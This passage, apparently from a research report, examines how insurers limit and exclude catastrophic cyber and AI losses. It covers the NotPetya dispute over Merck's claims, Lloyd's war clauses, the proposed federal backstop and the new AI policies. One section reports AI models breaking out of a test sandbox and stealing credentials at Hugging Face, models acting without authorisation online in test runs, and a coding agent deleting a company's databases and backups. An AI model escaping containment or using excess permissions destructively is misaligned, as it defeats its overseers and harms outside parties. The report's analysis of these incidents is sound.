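But investors base much of their view of the risk on the same vendors' models. Consider a bond that pays 8% above the safe rate and loses its whole value if insured losses pass $24bn. Investors would receive about four times their expected loss under CyberCube's model and about 16 times under Cyence's. The market price would not show whether investors thought the disaster likely or distrusted the models. Investors in an AI catastrophe bond would have even less evidence for checking a model.

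### Keeping limits low

The simplest protection is a low limit on how much each policy pays. Companies with revenue of $1m to $10m have an average limit of $780,000, and many insurers will not offer any client more than $5m or $10m. To insure a large company for more, a broker stacks policies from different insurers or divides a large policy between them. This keeps each insurer's loss on any one client manageable, but small losses on thousands of clients can still hit an insurer at once.

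Sublimits can reduce that exposure when an event's claims fall mainly under one part of the policy. A cloud provider's outage mostly leads to claims under the section on suppliers' failures, so an insurer can cap those payments in advance. Malware losses are harder to cap because they can be of several kinds, and it may be unclear whether many separate infections count as one event. In the costliest scenario that Georgiou et al. modelled, insurers owed nearly two and a half times their yearly premiums even though clients used only a small part of their total limits.

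Coverage limits also provide information that premiums leave out. An insurer that is unsure about a catastrophe may keep its price the same and sell less cover. If AI developers could buy $50m of catastrophe insurance cheaply, but nobody would sell them $5bn at any price, the refusal would reveal more about insurers' worries than the premium on the small policy. It would not show whether insurers thought a catastrophe was likely or just could not afford the payout if one happened.

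## What did excluding war and infrastructure failure do to cyber cover?

Excluding a loss that could strike many clients at once is cheaper for insurers than holding capital or buying reinsurance against it. Cyber insurers commonly exclude war and state-backed attacks, as well as failures of power, telecoms and other shared infrastructure. They rewrote the war exclusion during a long dispute over NotPetya, the malware that cost insurers about $3bn in 2017.

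### How NotPetya reached Merck

In *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, recounts how the NotPetya attack reached the American drug company Merck. The attackers first broke into the small Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a program that businesses used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government, and hid back doors in its updates. A Merck server in Ukraine checked for these updates automatically. On 27 June 2017 NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. It encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, but left the machines unusable.

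NotPetya reached at least 64 countries. Consultants for Merck's insurers concluded that people working for the Russian state had very likely launched it, yet it also spread to Russia, where it hit the country's largest oil producer.

Merck lost more than $1.4bn to NotPetya, according to National Law Review. It claimed under 26 property policies, which together would pay up to $1.75bn after Merck covered the first $150m. Full payment above that deductible would have been more than 40% of NotPetya's total insured cost. Because Merck claimed under property policies, its loss helps explain why the attack barely showed in cyber insurance loss ratios that year.

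Merck's policies covered all physical damage that they did not exclude, and they counted corrupted data as physical damage. They also covered lost business when a malicious act stopped Merck's computers. But they didn't mention cyberattacks by foreign states. Insurers call cover silent when a policy neither names nor excludes a risk and nobody has priced that risk. Merck's cover was only partly silent, because the policies named damage to data. The insurers later argued that an old exclusion removed attacks by states. If they believed this when they sold the policies, they had no reason to charge for such attacks.

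### Why the court read the exclusion narrowly

The exclusion removed cover for losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had put war exclusions into marine policies by the 18th century, and this phrase had been in use since the 1950s. In an earlier case about the herbicide Agent Orange, a New Jersey court explained that insurers use such clauses because they base their premiums on civilian losses and have no way to evaluate the dangers of war.

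Merck's insurers conceded that NotPetya might not be "warlike", but argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. The trial judge disagreed in December 2021. He noted that the insurers knew states were carrying out cyberattacks and had not changed the wording.

The Appellate Division upheld his decision on 1 May 2023. Under New Jersey law, an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts resolve any doubt in the policyholder's favour. The judges therefore chose the narrowest meaning of "hostile", which requires military action. They found that courts had applied similar clauses only to clear cases of war. In one case, a milk plant near Saigon burned down after an aircraft dropped a flare during military operations. The judges decided that NotPetya's attack on an accounting software company and its commercial customers was too far removed from any military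 objective.

*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, criticised the trial judge's similar reasoning. It described NotPetya as an attack on Ukraine by the military arm of the Russian government, which makes "non-military" a strange label for it. The appeal judges avoided that problem by ruling that the exclusion would not apply even if a government was responsible. They also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would apply to, so insurers that kept the old wording still don't know how far it protects them.

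The judges quoted an older ruling that insurers should expect courts to read exclusions narrowly and "should have calculated their premiums accordingly". On this view, an insurer's premiums should reflect the chance that it will have to pay for a loss it meant to exclude.

Merck had by then settled with many of its insurers, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). Eight were still contesting about $699m. They settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack, according to a report that Trout cites. The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer Zurich, also over a property policy. *When cyber insurance meets cyber war*, an unsigned article, reports that they settled too.

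### What the new clauses remove

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, began drafting new clauses long before the Merck case ended. The drafting took well over two years, according to Insurance Journal's *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023). The new clauses were meant to replace one that dated from 1938, as an underwriter pointed out in Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration*.

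The LMA published four model clauses in November 2021. They concern a "cyber operation", which means a use of computers by or on behalf of a state to disrupt or destroy information in another state. Criminals working for themselves are therefore outside the exclusion. The broadest clause, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, removes war and every cyber operation. *Exclusion No. 2* removes three kinds of cyber operation:

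- those carried out in the course of a war;
- retaliation between any of China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States;
- those that do major harm to a state's security, or to its functioning through an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities.

Clause No. 2 also sets sublimits for losses from all other cyber operations, and if the parties leave the amounts blank, there is no cover for those losses. Exclusion No. 3 has no such sublimits. Exclusion No. 4 provides the broadest cover because it keeps some cover for "bystanding" computers outside the state that suffered the major harm.

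At first, insurers could choose whether to use these clauses. In August 2022, Lloyd's announced that, from 31 March 2023, every standalone cyber policy sold there would have to exclude state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) points out that this could put Lloyd's at odds with insurers elsewhere, although Munich Re supported the change.

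The LMA revised its clauses in January 2023. The new version of *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* no longer mentions retaliation between major powers. It also excludes only "that part" of a loss that a war or a seriously harmful attack caused, so the policy can still cover the rest.

Lloyd's tightened its rules again in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), which sorts clauses into seven types. The table shows how the first four treat state-backed attacks.

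| Type | Attack as part of a war | Peacetime attack that seriously impairs a state | Other state-backed attacks | Permitted at Lloyd's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | Yes |
| 3 | Excluded | Excluded only inside that state | Not excluded | Yes |
| 4 | Excluded only inside the warring states | Excluded only inside that state | Not excluded | Not since January 2025 |

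Under Type 5 clauses, the seriousness of an attack depends on whether the state responded with force and whether infrastructure failed widely. Lloyd's allowed Type 6 clauses only until their temporary permissions expired. From July 2024, it banned Type 7, which means no clause or an inadequate one. Insurers can still cover attacks that are part of a conventional war, but only if they name that cover separately, for example in its own product.

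The LMA's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists wordings that the LMA has assessed, and about two-thirds of the entries are Type 3. The list doesn't show how many policies use each wording. In August 2026 the LMA's *Cyber war clauses* page still gave the Lloyd's bulletins of 2022 and 2024 as the current requirements.

If an attack like NotPetya seriously impaired Ukraine in peacetime, a company like Merck with a Type 3 policy would be paid for its computers in New Jersey but not for those in Ukraine. With a Type 2 policy, it would be paid for neither. If the attack was part of a war, neither policy would pay anywhere. Whether the 2017 attack was part of a war would be open to argument. The Merck judges placed NotPetya outside any armed conflict, but Russia and Ukraine had been fighting an undeclared war since 2014, and under the new clauses a war need not be declared.

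However, the LMA wrote these clauses for cyber policies, and Merck's losses fell on property policies. Adding the clauses to cyber policies does not affect silent cover in other kinds of policy.

### Power cuts and internet failures

Cyber policies also commonly exclude failures of outside infrastructure. The insurer Beazley excludes failures of satellites, power, utilities and telecommunications, including the internet, unless the client directly controls them. A standard American cyber form published by PropertyCasualty360 (2021) similarly excludes failures of outside power and communications. Reed Smith's *Navigating common exclusions in cyber policies* also lists gas and water.

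In *What if a major cyber attack strikes critical infrastructure?*, Munich Re explains why it considers failures of critical infrastructure uninsurable. A blackout that lasted for days would stop work at most companies in the region and outlast the waiting periods in their policies. An attack on the system that directs internet traffic to the right addresses could have a similar effect on online businesses. Munich Re sees no adequate way to model such failures. It will cover equipment that a client controls, such as a back-up generator, and failures at most outside IT suppliers.

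An infrastructure exclusion is easier to apply than a war exclusion because it depends on what failed, not who caused it. An insurer that excludes blackouts doesn't have to find out whether a storm, a software error or a foreign army cut the power. For the same reason, the exclusion can remove cover for far more than acts of war. Some insurers combine the two exclusions to satisfy Lloyd's.

### The case for excluding catastrophe

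Insurers argue that some losses are too large for them to survive. Policy limits cap what they owe each client, but thousands of clients could claim at once. Leader's Edge reports in *Backstopping losses* that estimates for a single severe cyber incident range from $2.8bn to $1tn. The highest estimate equals more than 60 years of worldwide cyber premiums. Much of that loss would be uninsured, but a small share of it could bankrupt insurers, and then clients with ordinary claims would go unpaid too.

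Lloyd's is particularly worried about states because they may attack to stop another country from functioning. It accepts that some state-backed attacks pose no such danger, and that accidents or criminals can also cause widespread losses. It argues that clear exclusions let insurers price the remaining risks properly and reduce disputes, according to *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (Today's General Counsel, 2022).

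The solvency argument is strong. Stretching a phrase from the 1950s to exclude war after a disaster is a poor way to protect an insurer. A client that reads a clear exclusion beforehand can at least try to save money, look for other cover or prepare its systems.

### The case against

Critics doubt that the new wording is clear. In *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), the law firm Allens asks when disruption to an essential service becomes "major". It warns that a bank or hospital could lose its cover after any significant attack, because its own business counts as an essential service. Several later clauses reduce this risk. The Lloyd's Market Association notes that some wordings from AIG and Zurich don't treat a state as impaired when an attack hits only the policyholder.

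Attribution, the question of who carried out an attack, is harder to settle. The original clauses gave most weight to the judgment of the government of the country where the affected computer was located. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference and paid nothing. If the government took too long or gave no answer, the insurer had to prove attribution with other evidence.

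Another law firm, Carey Olsen, sees problems with relying on official attribution. Governments have political reasons to accuse another state or to keep quiet, and an accusation could now also cost their own companies an insurance payout. BENS, a group of business executives concerned with national security, points out in *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024) that hostile states hide their links to hackers. An attack like NotPetya would also involve dozens of governments, which might disagree about who was responsible.

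The 2023 revision addresses part of this criticism by removing the sentence that barred payment during the wait. The client and insurer now consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's statement. Some versions omit attribution altogether. An insurer at Lloyd's can use these only with permission (*Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated*, 2023), and must show that it has another way to determine attribution or doesn't need one.

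A client with thousands of disabled computers still can't wait years to learn whether its insurer will pay. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* suggests that an insurer may pay for the emergency response while it investigates, but reserve the right to refuse the rest. Merck's insurers first cited the war exclusion nine months after the attack. If a dispute over a 2026 attack took as long as Merck's, it would end in 2033.

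In *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022), Anderson Kill also criticises Lloyd's from the policyholders' side, describing its exclusions as a further obstacle for companies that already struggle to buy adequate cover. The exclusions remove cover for the events that a company would find hardest to survive on its own. A large company can usually pay for a week of repairs without insurance, but not for the loss of its customers, suppliers and electricity at once.

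### What an exclusion takes out of a premium

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a $2m loss from ordinary crime and a 0.5% chance of a $100m loss from a state-backed attack. Its expected loss is:

5% × $2m + 0.5% × $100m = $0.1m + $0.5m = $0.6m a year

If the policy excludes the state-backed attack, the expected payout is $0.1m. An insurer that charges $0.2m for this policy can expect a healthy loss ratio of 50%. The premium may be accurate for what the policy covers, but the policy excludes five-sixths of the company's expected loss. If the yearly chance of the state-backed attack doubles to 1%, the company's expected loss rises to $1.1m, but the insurer has no reason to change the premium.

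The exclusion also removes most of the risk load. Suppose the insurer has to set aside the full amount it might pay, and its investors want an extra 5% a year on that capital. Covering both losses would cost $5.7m a year before expenses, of which $5.1m is the cost of capital. Covering only the $2m loss would cost $0.2m. The exclusion therefore lowers the expected payout by 83% and the price by 96%. This is much of what insurers mean when they say exclusions let them sell the rest of the cover.

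These figures assume that the exclusion always works. If q is the chance that it does when the large loss occurs, then:

expected payout = $0.1m + (1 − q) × $0.5m

| Chance that the exclusion works | Expected payout | Share of the company's expected loss omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.60m | None |
| 50% | $0.35m | 42% |
| 80% | $0.20m | 67% |
| 100% | $0.10m | 83% |

When an exclusion's wording is unclear, the premium partly reflects the insurer's guess about a future lawsuit. Someone who saw only the premium could not tell whether an expected payout of $0.35m came from an exclusion with an even chance of failing, or from a policy with no exclusion and an insurer who thinks the large attack is half as likely.

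It is hard to tell whether cyber clients got a discount for the cover they lost. Prices fell 22% between mid-2022 and 2025, while Lloyd's was introducing its rules, but falling loss ratios and stronger competition could explain that. Insurers that had never charged for covering state-backed attacks would also have had no discount to give for excluding them.

### Who bears the excluded loss

The company bears the uninsured loss first. If the company in the example has $20m in assets, a $100m loss bankrupts it, and the other $80m falls on creditors, employees, customers or the government. The harm can also spread to people with no connection to the victim. In *Cyber Insurance* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the example of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, after which parts of the United States briefly ran short of petrol.

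A company that bears its own excluded losses still has a reason to prevent them. Exclusions are worse in liability insurance because the excluded harm falls on other people. If a frontier developer's policy excluded state-backed theft of a model, and the thieves used the model to cause a disaster, the victims could claim only against the developer's own assets. An insurance mandate is supposed to cover losses larger than those assets, and it would fail to do so in this case if it allowed such exclusions.

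### A federal backstop

Some American officials and insurers want the federal government to pay for part of a cyber catastrophe, as it would after a large terrorist attack. The existing terrorism programme could cover some cyberattacks, but only if the Treasury certified them as terrorism. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann describes a 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that many cyberattacks would not qualify. An attack might not be violent or dangerous enough, it might not be clearly intended to coerce the public or the government, or the damage might fall outside the area the programme covers. The GAO suggested that a backstop for cyberterrorism might need to be a separate programme with clearer conditions.

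Progress toward a federal backstop has been slow. In June 2022 the GAO recommended that the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and CISA jointly assess whether a federal response was needed. In November 2023 a Treasury official announced a "tentative conclusion" that any backstop would focus on catastrophic risk, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023). The Federal Insurance Office (2024) reported that the two agencies had finished deciding whether a response was warranted and were exploring what form it should take. Livesay's *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository* (2025) reports that RAND, a research organisation, also saw a case for exploring federal support and proposed collecting incident data for it.

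In March 2026 the Treasury asked for public comments on cyber losses and on changes to the terrorism programme that might lead more companies to buy cyberterrorism cover. A month later it had still not told the GAO when it would finish the assessment.

Congress has meanwhile concentrated on renewing the terrorism programme, which expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it for seven years (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The Senate passed its own extension without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The bills set different thresholds, which Congress still had to reconcile (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

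A government backstop would help victims and might bring back excluded cover, but its effect on premiums would depend on whether the government charged for it. The terrorism programme pays 80% of losses above insurers' own share. According to Hermann, a House committee voted 49–2 against an amendment that would have lowered the 80% to 70% and required a study of charging insurers an annual fee.

Suppose the government paid 80% of the $100m loss in the example and charged nothing. The insurer's expected payout would be $0.2m, and taxpayers would bear the other $0.4m. The company would have full cover, but its premium would still leave out two-thirds of the risk. The government would have to charge a fee to put that part back into the price, and to set the fee it would need its own estimate of how likely the catastrophe was.

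## How have insurers treated AI risk so far?

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry today is in policies that don't mention AI. If a company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions, the company may claim under its general liability policy, which covers injury and damage to outsiders. If the chatbot gives bad financial advice, the claim may fall under a professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in a firm's services. If a criminal uses AI to break into the company's network, the company will probably claim under its cyber policy. Insurers designed these policies for older risks and have only recently begun to exclude AI from some and explicitly cover it in others.

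### Silent cover and the 90% estimate

Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares this silent cover to the unpriced cyber cover that insurers found in their traditional policies a decade ago. The law firm Jones Day agrees in *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) that many ordinary policies already cover some AI risks. Another law firm, Fenwick, says most of the silent cover is in cyber policies and technology companies' professional liability policies.

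Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026, a figure they credit to a fact sheet by the broker Aon. Several of them work for Aon or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which both stand to gain if more businesses buy AI cover. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

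The figure also depends on what counts as exposure. Suppose an insurer has sold a $10m cyber policy that doesn't mention AI and a $1m policy that does. Measured by policy limits, 91% of its exposure is silent. But if AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a full loss on the first policy and a 2% chance on the second, the expected losses are $10,000 and $20,000, so only a third of the exposure is silent when measured by expected loss. Other evidence supports the broader point that silence is common. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), RAND reported in September 2026 that most insurers' policies still did not address AI.

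Silent cover makes premiums less informative about AI risk, because insurers set them without asking how a client uses AI. It also slows learning, because an insurer that pays an AI claim under an old policy may record it as an ordinary cyber or negligence claim, and then it can't tell how much AI is costing it. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, the organisers warned that most answers reflected opinion rather than data, because insurers collected little information about clients' use of AI.

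Trout and colleagues cite that survey as a sign that underwriters are too relaxed. Nearly half of the underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is loose, since the two surveys asked different questions, and a company that uses AI only to summarise documents may not need such a system.

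A client with silent cover may not find out what its policy covers until it makes a claim. Merck won its dispute over NotPetya, but in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. CSIS cites that ruling as a warning to businesses that assume their old policies will cover AI.

### What the exclusions remove

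The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that most American commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One main part of these policies covers bodily injury and property damage, and the other covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and copying someone's work in an advertisement.

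As AI Central's *The coverage gap* explains, form CG 40 47 removes generative AI claims from both parts, while CG 40 48 removes them only from the second. The table shows how the forms apply to three kinds of claim.

| Claim against the policyholder | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's installation guide causes a flood | Excluded | Not excluded |
| An AI-written brochure copies protected work | Excluded | Excluded |
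| An AI-written summary defames a company | Excluded | Excluded |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that trains on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. AI Central thinks this is broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. It is less clear whether it would include a system that only adjusts a building's heating. Trout and colleagues point out that the definition does not distinguish a program that writes text and then waits from an agent that carries out a long series of actions, though the risks are very different.

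Some insurers have proposed broader wording of their own. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims about products that merely incorporate it. CSIS objects that a client could lose its cover because an opposing lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI claims would "likely increase over time", but that it had no plans to use the exclusion yet.

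State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, The Information reported in April 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The 80% is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many policies now exclude AI. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) notes that more than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions, but not all of them have put them into use. According to CSIS, nobody has combined the states' records nationally.

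A second widely quoted number overstates insurers' retreat. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 13 as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. CSIS presents these results as showing where insurers have retreated, but many of the 90 would be excluded even if AI weren't involved. An employment policy, for example, doesn't cover patent disputes, whether a person or a machine infringed the patent.

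### Policies that name AI

Cyber insurers have mostly moved in the other direction, towards affirmative cover, which names a risk and states the terms for covering it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, describes amendments in which leading cyber insurers confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, and that a payment made on the instructions of a deepfake counts as fraud.

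These amendments often have low sublimits. A company with $5m of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for AI claims. The engineering firm Arup lost $25.6m after staff joined a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues, so a $500,000 sublimit would have covered about 2% of its loss. Phillips is also less impressed by the cyber market as a whole, and complains that many insurers still either exclude AI risk entirely or don't mention it in their policies.

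A few specialists sell policies designed for AI. The table shows some of the products that CSIS and AI Central describe.

| Product | What it covers | Reported limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI tool that performs worse than agreed | Client and insurer agree on a target accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false output and breaches of regulation | Up to $25m |
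| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50m; the client must meet AIUC's own standard |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Injury, damage and advertising claims against small businesses | For small and medium businesses only |
| QBE | Fines under the EU's AI Act | The client must show that it follows the Act's governance rules |

Suppose a lender and its insurer agree that an AI screening tool should get no more than 5% of applications wrong. If the tool checks 100,000 applications and gets 8% wrong, it has made 3,000 more errors than agreed. If the policy pays $50 for each extra error, the insurer owes $150,000. The insurer doesn't have to decide whether anyone was negligent, and it can test the tool before setting a price.

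Other insurers rely more on a client's precautions. AIUC requires outside evaluators to test its clients' systems every quarter, and Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI. Beazley's approach may share the weaknesses of the cyber questionnaires described earlier. QBE's condition goes further, but it narrows the cover, because a client that follows the rules is less likely to be fined.

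HSB's product covers much of what CG 40 47 removes. Munich Re's head of AI insurance has predicted that exclusions will create "repurchase demand", in which companies pay separately for cover they used to have. Munich Re would profit from this demand, but selling AI cover separately could also make prices more informative, because an insurer has to decide what the cover is worth before selling it. Trout and colleagues call the current products expensive, scarce and often narrow.

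### One faulty model and thousands of claims

Insurers say they are cautious mainly because AI losses could be correlated. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Insurers could pay a large number of claims if each were small. Ten thousand claims averaging $40,000 would total $400m, but at an average of $1m they would total $10bn, about two-thirds of a year's cyber premiums worldwide. An insurer with silent cover can't tell which total is more realistic, because it doesn't know how many of its clients use the same model or what they use it for.

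Trout and colleagues write that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Elsewhere they define this more narrowly as the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the market where businesses pay to connect their own software to a model. Their source is Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic. An earlier Menlo survey gave Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). On those figures, a fault at one provider would affect at most about a third of the market, unless the other providers' models had the same flaw. These are shares of usage rather than of companies, so they don't show how many policyholders could claim.

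AI providers' contracts leave most of the loss with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company pays $100,000 a year for a model and a fault costs it $5m, it can recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI. The company or its insurer bears the other $4.9m. Large providers protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but CSIS notes that this protection doesn't extend to injuries, discrimination or cyberattacks.

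Some insurers therefore exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. Trout and colleagues favour excluding losses that come from the underlying model, at least for now, but they warn that insurers will struggle to apply this exclusion. When an AI agent sends money to the wrong account, the model may have made the mistake, or the client may have configured the agent badly. Investigators need records of the agent's instructions and actions to tell which happened, and many companies don't keep them.

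Insurers must also decide whether repeated mistakes count as one loss or many. Suppose a chatbot gives the same false advice to 40 customers, each of whom wins $100,000. The policy has a $5m limit and a deductible of $100,000 per loss. The insurer pays nothing if these count as 40 separate losses, but $3.9m if they count as one.

### When there is no human intruder

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had stolen credentials and moved through its systems for most of four days. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safeguards turned off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them and reached the internet.

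Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

A company in Hugging Face's position has a fairly ordinary cyber claim, because an outsider entered its network without permission. Its insurer could still dispute the claim if the policy defines an attacker as a person. Reuters reports that companies are trying to work out whether an autonomous system fits the usual definitions and who is liable for what it does.

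The developer's position is harder because nobody broke into its network, so it would need liability cover for damage its own system did to a stranger. According to CSIS, companies have been advised to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an agent's actions. Hugging Face also had no contract with OpenAI that set out who would pay. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100m of computing power to improve defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

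An agent can also cause a loss without breaking into a system. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's main databases and their backups in nine seconds, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent used a valid credential with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a policy that covers unauthorised access might not pay for this kind of loss, because there was no attacker. Not every policy has this gap. CrowdStrike's faulty update didn't involve an attacker either, and it still led to cyber claims.

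Insurers have been reviewing their policy wording, but they haven't agreed on how to treat AI risk. On 10 July, before OpenAI had admitted its part in the break-in, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. In August, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were all reviewing their cyber policies, according to Reuters. Beazley confirmed in September that its cyber and technology policies covered AI-driven attacks. That should help victims, but it doesn't settle what happens when a client's own agent causes the damage.

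On 23 September the insurer AXA XL and the security firm S-RM published four AI loss scenarios: deepfake fraud, a data breach, harm from a defective output, and an outage at an AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies but, as Hinton points out, did not say which ones. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* also warns that a single event could trigger several policies. In mid-November, Phillips was still criticising insurers for leaving clients to guess. The summer's break-ins caused no reported damage, so they may never lead to the court rulings that would settle the matter.

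### What frontier developers can buy

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had secured up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, five times that limit, to settle a copyright lawsuit, and used its own funds. Kalinich, whose firm arranged OpenAI's cover, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for such companies.

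For comparison, Merck's property policies would have paid up to $1.75bn. Copyright claims and other lawsuits already give insurers reason to be careful with OpenAI, so its low limit of $300m doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe. But they would pay little if one happened. Trout and colleagues describe a disaster with about $100bn of direct damage, and the limit would cover 0.3% of that.

Developers therefore bear most of their own risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captives, insurance companies that they would own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance, but until a reinsurer takes on some of the risk, its premiums only move money within the same group. Anthropic has also reportedly considered paying future settlements with investors'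 money, which would involve no premium.

### How the sequence compares with cyber

Lawyers and insurers often say AI is following the same pattern as cyber risk, which insurers first excluded from general policies and then covered separately. The dates in the table come from CSIS.

| Step | Cyber | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist policies | Late 1990s | 2018, with aiSure |
| Standard exclusions from general liability | 2000s and 2010s | January 2026 |
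| Major incidents that gave insurers loss data | 2013 to 2017 | Few so far |
| Instruction to state whether each policy covers the risk | Lloyd's, in stages from January 2020 | Proposed in 2026 |

Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market for AI cover to grow, as one did for cyber. The new products lend some support to this view, since a limit of $50m is already a substantial fraction of the $120m of cyber cover that large American corporations buy on average.

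CSIS is more pessimistic, partly because it thinks correlated losses are a much bigger problem for AI than for cyber insurance. It argues that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a defect in a model could affect thousands of companies. This understates the problem in cyber insurance, where NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both hit many companies at once. The difference is probably one of degree, and its size will depend on how many important decisions companies hand over to the same few models.

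Cyber insurers rewrote their war exclusions after NotPetya, but some AI insurers have already excluded failures that hit many clients, before any large loss of that kind. Their premiums will therefore leave out that risk from the start.

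## Can insurers price a catastrophe that has never happened?

Nuclear power provides the best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act required American reactor operators to carry liability insurance and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their capital to provide the cover through a joint association, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). Trout argues that they have successfully priced a rare and severe risk with very little loss data. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000, and Trout writes that the accident record later proved the insurers more accurate.

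### Working back from a reactor's premium

The 1981 study is a report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, wanted to know what it would cost utilities to insure each other against having to dismantle a reactor after an accident. To estimate how often that would happen, they looked at the accident record, the 1975 study and the premiums that operators were already paying. Their formula for the premiums is a fuller version of the one for cyber rate schedules:

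P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A)

P is the yearly chance of a loss that uses up the whole policy, R is the premium and S is the limit. F is the share of expected claims that comes from such losses rather than smaller ones. N is the share of the premium that goes to expenses. A covers everything else that affects the price, such as investment income and refunds, and equals 1 if nothing else does.

In 1981 ANI charged between $1m and $1.75m a year for $300m of cover against damage to a reactor. The researchers set N at 30% and F at 75%. With A at 1, the lower premium gives:

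P = $1m × 0.75 × 0.70 ÷ $300m = 0.175%, or once in 571 years

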